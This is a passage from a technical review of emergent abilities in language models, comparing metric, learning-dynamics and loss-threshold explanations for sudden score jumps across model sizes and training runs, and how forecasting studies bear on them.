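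In the counting task, models with one layer were almost perfect on sequences of the lengths in their training data, but all failed on longer ones, however wide the models were. Size therefore does set a hard lower limit, as in the formula for hidden units by Nam and colleagues. But a graph with one run per size may not show a jump until well above that limit, where a run is more likely to succeed.

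Larger models can also be less likely to score above 50%. With four layers, average accuracy on the counting task fell as the models became wider, then recovered. The runs that scored above 50% kept improving throughout, and only their share of all runs fell and rose again. Someone who saw only the average would probably conclude that the wider models were worse at counting.

### Relearning to answer exam questions

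Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then continued training the whole model on news articles mixed with practice questions for MMLU, the four-option exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

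| Share of MMLU questions in training | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0 for most runs |
| 10% | One group near 0, another at 25% or higher |
| Over 20% | Around or above 25% for all runs |

Size had a similar effect. With 10% MMLU questions, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around or above 25%, the chance level.

The smaller model's runs also split into separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text across runs had one smooth peak. This is hard to reconcile with a strict loss-threshold account, in which models with the same training data and the same loss should have the same MMLU score.

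However, the runs near 0 did worse than random guessing because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, these models failed to respond in the multiple-choice format. Much of the split therefore comes from whether a model has relearned to answer with a letter, rather than from its knowledge of the material.

Using the loss doesn't solve this problem. A model that gives each of the four answer letters a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on the correct one. A second model that gives 99% of the probability to other tokens and divides the rest equally between the letters has a loss of 6.0. Neither model gives the correct letter more probability than the other three, but their losses would put them in different groups. The correct letter's share of the four letters' combined probability is 0.25 in both cases, so it would be a better measure of knowledge.

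Replacing the top of a trained model is also a poor substitute for training a new one. All 80 runs share the same pretrained lower layers, and the original model could already answer MMLU questions. The experiment measures how reliably a damaged model recovers an ability, which may differ from how reliably a new model acquires it. The evidence for the larger model may also be weaker than it appears, because the paper's main text reports 80 runs per mixture but an appendix reports 20.

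### Two rules for forming a question

A grammar experiment in the same paper avoids both problems because the models are trained from scratch and answer in the right format. For each set-up, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

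Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data. The other training sentences, which the models only had to copy, could still favour one rule. When 90% of these sentences had a structure that favoured the correct rule, three-layer models formed a single group at around 70% accuracy on new sentences that distinguish the two rules. The six-layer models each applied one rule consistently. Most scored 100%, but some applied the wrong rule and scored 0%. This split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

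This is good evidence that chance can decide which of two solutions a network learns. In all three tasks on which Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch, though, the test differs from the training data in a way that allows more than one solution. For example, a network can get 35-digit sums right with a method that fails on 40 digits. Zhao and colleagues note that results usually vary much less when the test resembles the training data. GPT-3's training text may have included plenty of three-digit sums, so its scores could vary less between runs than these experiments suggest.

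### Late learners and failed runs

Baherwani and colleagues ran a more realistic test, with far fewer seeds, on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Ten complete training runs are available for each size. On the prompt that repeats the numbers from 1 to 9, all ten runs of each of the two largest models succeeded. At smaller sizes, some runs had not learned the task when training ended.

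A run counts as successful if the correct token has the highest probability at the end of training. This criterion is a threshold, but in the runs examined, the probability itself also jumped during training. The step at which it jumped varied widely between runs with the same model size, and larger models learned earlier on average.

Sudden learning during training can produce a jump across model sizes. If large models tend to learn a skill before training ends and small models would need longer, the finished models will differ sharply. Suppose a model learns twice as fast for every tenfold increase in size. In the two-parameter product model, a skill climbs from 10% to 90% in about one doubling of training time. Among models that all stop at the same step, the same climb would take about a tenfold increase in size. The two largest GPT-3 models differ 13-fold in size, so the whole climb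 could happen between them.

Random timing can also explain why the results form two groups. Suppose a skill takes 2,000 steps to rise, and the rise starts at a random point within a 100,000-step period. If all the runs stop late in that period, only about 2% will be partway through the rise. If the rise took 50,000 steps instead, about half would be. Abrupt learning at unpredictable times should therefore produce two clear groups, although they can also appear when runs settle on different solutions.

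A network that is learning late would succeed with more training, but one that has converged on the wrong solution might not. The Pythia results look more like late learning. The grammar results look more like competing solutions, since the failed models consistently apply the wrong rule after 600,000 training steps.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn earlier partly because they have more attention heads, each of which may have an independent chance of learning the right pattern. In a hypothetical case where each head had a 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. Adding heads would then steadily raise the chance of success, as Zhao and colleagues propose, even though each success is sudden.

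Their artificial tasks partly support this idea, since adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. Adding layers helped on their task with rows of coloured cells but not on their parity task, which a single layer was enough to learn reliably and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps. The total number of parameters is therefore a crude way to predict when a skill will appear, because the same increase can come from adding heads or layers.

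GPT-3's published addition scores come from one model at each size, so nobody can tell from them whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would also have scored 8.4%.

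## Telling the sources apart when both may be at work

A model can learn a skill abruptly, and a test's scoring can exaggerate the jump. Zhao (2026), in the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that both explanations can be true at once. A network may gradually learn several component skills and then combine them into a new circuit, while the benchmark records only a change from fail to pass. Researchers then have to work out how much of the jump comes from learning and how much from scoring.

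### An abrupt skill under exact match

The following calculation is new and combines the formulas of the metric and dynamics accounts. Suppose the per-token probability p follows the sigmoid of the two-parameter product model and starts at 0.001:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + 999·exp(−t))

Time is again in units of 1/(2ηP), where η is the learning rate and P is the skill's frequency. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p(t), its exact-match score is p(t)^10. For comparison, the table includes a gradual learner, whose p follows the one-parameter curve 1 − exp(−t/2) and improves from the start. The last column gives the time the score takes to reach 90% divided by the time it takes to reach 10%.

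| Learner and score | Midpoint | Time from 10% to 90% | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, p | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Abrupt, exact match on 10 tokens | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Abrupt, exact match on 100 tokens | 11.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gradual, p | 1.4 | 4.4 | 22 |
| Gradual, exact match on 10 tokens | 5.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Exact match moves the midpoint of the abrupt learner's rise from 6.9 to 9.5 but shortens the rise only from 4.4 to 3.2 units. Longer answers delay the rise further but barely sharpen it, since it takes at least 3.1 units however long the answer is. On a linear time axis, exact match therefore mainly delays a jump that is already present in p.

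The effect is larger on a logarithmic axis, where the same amount of training takes up less space the later it comes. On that axis, the rise narrows from almost one doubling of training time to about half a doubling. In the power-law version of the metric account, by contrast, longer answers shift the curve along a logarithmic axis without steepening it.

For the gradual learner, exact match instead creates a delay that p doesn't have. The learner's score is only 1% at time 2 but 60% at time 6. This S-shaped curve looks much like the abrupt learner's p, so one such curve isn't enough to identify the source of the jump. Measuring p would quickly identify it, because at time 2 the gradual learner's p is already 0.63 and the abrupt learner's is 0.007.

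Real tasks are more complicated than this. The product model describes skill strength, which isn't strictly a probability. A language model that correctly predicts that a digit comes next also starts with a p of about 0.1 instead of 0.001. Errors cluster too, and in the extreme case, where they all fall in the same answers, exact match equals p and adds no delay.

### What each account predicts

Several experiments could separate the accounts. Researchers have run all of them on language models in some form, though two only partly:

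| Test | Metric account | Dynamics account | Loss-threshold account | Run on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure | The jump becomes a smooth rise | The jump remains | The score stays at chance until the threshold | Yes |
| Add test questions | Weak models improve steadily | Weak models barely improve | Weak models stay at chance | Yes |
| Shorten the answer to one token | The jump disappears | The jump comes earlier but remains | The rise starts at the same loss | Partly, with four- and five-digit answers from GPT-3 |
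| Train with many random seeds | Runs have similar values of p | Some runs learn late or not at all | Runs with equal loss have equal scores | Yes, mostly on small models |
| Make the skill rarer in the data | p rises more slowly but still smoothly | Onset time grows in inverse proportion to frequency (product model) | No prediction, because the data changed | Partly, without measuring onset times on web text |

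Rescoring is the most direct of these tests and needs no new training. It works only if the continuous measure still reflects the ability. On multiple-choice questions, this means the measure must compare the right option with the wrong ones. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU this way and still found a late start. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) also report that the late start remains under a probability-based measure, on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions.

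More test questions help less than one might expect when answers are long. At time 6 in the example, the abrupt learner's p is 0.29, yet it would give a perfect ten-token answer only about four times in a million. Even with the 100,000 attempts per question that Hu and colleagues allowed, it would have about a two-in-three chance of never succeeding on a given question. A score of zero on a strict test is therefore weak evidence that p is still near its starting value.

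The effect of answer length also doesn't show whether an ability was learned abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each extra digit multiplied GPT-3's exact-match score by a roughly constant factor. This confirms that exact match multiplies per-token probabilities, but the same pattern would appear whether p, the probability of getting a token right, rose smoothly or abruptly. The accounts differ on one-token answers, where the exact-match score is simply p.

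Training models with many random seeds can show whether runs still split into failures and successes under a continuous measure, as they did in the addition experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues. To show that a single run learned abruptly, researchers also need to measure that run repeatedly during training.

Changing how often a skill appears in the training data tests the product model's predicted timing but not its predicted curve shape, because the one-parameter model predicts the same delays. Nam and colleagues observed these delays in a small transformer trained on parity tasks. In language models, Gu and colleagues ran mixture experiments with biographies, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues ran them with exam questions. Both groups compared models at the end of training, so their results show that frequency matters, but not whether onset time is inversely proportional to it. A better experiment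 would vary the share of three-digit sums in ordinary training text and record p at closely spaced checkpoints.

### Mixed questions and prompts

Zhao recommends some further checks, including scoring easy and hard questions separately. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard, and five models of increasing size score as follows:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (%) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
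| Hard questions (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Whole test (%) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Judging by the whole-test score, nothing seems to happen until the fourth model, although scores on the hard questions rise by ten points at every step. This late start comes from averaging two groups of questions whose scores move in opposite directions, not from exact match or abrupt learning.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's performance. Zhao suggests comparing results with and without solved examples, since a model may fail because it can't infer the task from them. To show that a new mechanism caused a jump, researchers should also find the mechanism's parts inside the network and check that removing them removes the ability.

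### Does the underlying probability extrapolate?

Forecasting can also help tell the two apart. If only the score jumps, the underlying probabilities should follow one smooth curve on both sides of the jump, and measurements on weak models should predict the results of stronger ones. If the probabilities themselves jump, extending their earlier curve should give wrong predictions for models past the jump.

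*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known forecast of this kind from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. OpenAI fitted a power law to the mean log pass rate of smaller models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated from it. The smaller models used up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast was for an average, and OpenAI noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

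Using the log pass rate makes sense on the metric account. If a program has n tokens and the model must get all of them right, the pass rate is p^n and its logarithm is n·log p. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of token losses. Real programs can be correct in many ways, so this is only an approximation.

The same year, Hu and colleagues published a forecast for their 2.4-billion-parameter model that was also accurate, to within 0.003 percentage points on HumanEval. But both forecasts depended on smaller models that sometimes succeeded. If a model never solves a problem, its log pass rate on that problem isn't finite and can't be extrapolated. Berti and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

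### Two opposite verdicts on forecasting

In 2025, two groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether test scores can be forecast. Krajewski and colleagues argued that accuracy follows a simple law. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted each of twelve benchmarks with

Q = exp(−A/C^γ)

where C is training compute and A and γ are constants for that benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. For models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with the largest, 5.6 points, on the GSM8K word problems.

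This is the same kind of formula that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match, with compute in place of model size. It gives an S-shaped curve with no break, which is consistent with the metric account. However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it without the runs that scored less than five points above chance, because these small scores varied too much. The fit therefore leaves out the part of the curve where the accounts disagree most. A skill that appeared abruptly at a threshold could follow the same formula once scores were well above chance.

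They also acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Compute alone isn't enough to predict when an ability will appear, because the training data also matter. When they trained models only on C4, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, while accuracy on eight other tasks rose more than ten points above chance.

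They also compared their direct formula with a two-stage method that first predicts the loss on the correct answer from compute, then converts that loss into accuracy. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second. So even when p changes smoothly, it can be a poor tool for forecasting scores, quite apart from the problem of predicting the wrong options.

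Lourie and colleagues (2025) found predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks, but this conflicts with the findings above less than it seems to. They tested whether accuracy was a linear function of a transformed pre-training loss, and counted sigmoid curves as breakthroughs because these are hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve that is itself S-shaped, so a task could count as irregular in one study and predictable in the other even if the models behaved the same way in both.

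Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and used twelve popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues reanalysed a broader set of tasks from earlier work. In the second study, changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which training dataset seemed better for a task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Together, the studies suggest that accuracy is often predictable when the recipe stays fixed and it has already risen above chance, but neither shows that anyone can predict when that rise will begin.

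More detailed measurements have improved forecasts within a single training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses token-level statistics recorded while a model reads worked solutions, such as how often the next token is among the model's top five guesses. The researchers used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from ordinary loss and 5.5 from compute.

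This supports the idea that probabilities contain useful information that accuracy misses, but it is weaker evidence that skills improve smoothly. Patel and colleagues chose the one of 80 candidate statistics that extrapolated best in an earlier part of the run, so they deliberately selected smooth curves. Forecasts from compute were better on three of the ten benchmarks, and all the results come from one model.

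### Forecasts made while the score is at chance

The hardest case is an ability that no available model has. Snell and colleagues approached it through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and described each score with a simple bent line:

score = floor + slope · max(E − L, 0)

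Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the pre-training loss at which improvement begins, so weaker models started to succeed. More fine-tuning examples raised it further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which improvement would begin without fine-tuning.

The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases it used only models with at most a quarter of the compute needed to reach the ability. That is impressive because those models still scored at chance. But loss falls slowly with size, so an error of 0.1 may be large in practice. In the earlier invented example for the loss-threshold account, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 doubled the required model size.

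On the flat part of the curve, the models had probably learned more than ordinary prompts revealed. The most useful forecasts often came from a few hundred fine-tuning examples, which seems too few to teach a model most of the material in an exam. Drawing out this hidden knowledge moved the point where scores began to rise, but the fine-tuned scores still had a flat part and a bend.

Abrupt learning can have its own early sign, so a successful forecast doesn't prove that only the metric jumped. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head that forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed on an artificial language, and they learned to copy between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training.

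The runs learned in almost the same order as their previous-token heads appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the head typically appeared 975 steps before the change. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Early improvement in copying was unrelated to when the runs learned.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest product model. In that model, a skill's strength grows by a constant factor during the plateau, so an early measurement of performance should predict the rise. Howe's result fits better with a circuit whose first part grows before the output improves much. But another result agrees well with the product model. Across 80 runs, the early sign appeared about 84% of the way through the time needed to learn the skill, even when the learning rate changed.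 If all stages of learning slow down together when the learning rate falls, that fraction should stay about the same.

Using the rule requires detailed knowledge of the circuit. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head also formed in ten runs that could not learn induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten, but also requiring an early improvement in copying removed them. Howe is the sole author of this preprint, and the main experiments use very small models. But Howe fixed the rules before testing them on new configurations, which makes the forecasts more convincing than curves fitted afterwards.

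Howe also measured copying in public Pythia models by how much repeating a random sequence reduced the loss, a measure with no cutoff. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the reduction was only 0.022. At the next checkpoint examined, after about twice as much training, it was 9.7, which corresponds to a typical probability about 16,000 times as high. The jump is therefore in the probability itself. The previous-token head had already formed at the earlier checkpoint.

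### Small models that need more tuning

Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, may also distort comparisons across sizes, because small models seem to be more sensitive to these choices. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't see the law at all with 4 combinations of settings per size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

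At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings is therefore more likely to make small models look worse than they could be, which could exaggerate a late rise in performance as models get larger, even with a continuous measure. The experiment measured loss on text, so it doesn't show that poor tuning caused any particular reported jump, but tuning small models well would make comparisons across sizes more trustworthy.

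### Jumps between commercial models

Commercial releases are much worse evidence because developers change almost everything at once. After pre-training, they usually train a model further to follow instructions or solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which this later training brought out abilities the model already had, leaving large differences between models with similar training compute.

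Suppose the best score on a new test is 1% in spring, from one company's model, and 60% in autumn, from another company's. The comparison mixes two companies' data, training methods and model sizes. The test setup may also have changed, for example if the second model had extra tools for keeping notes.

The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether such a rise comes from abrupt learning or from the metric. Distinguishing them would take a series of models trained on the same data with the same method and tested in the same way, with a record of their probabilities as well as their final scores.
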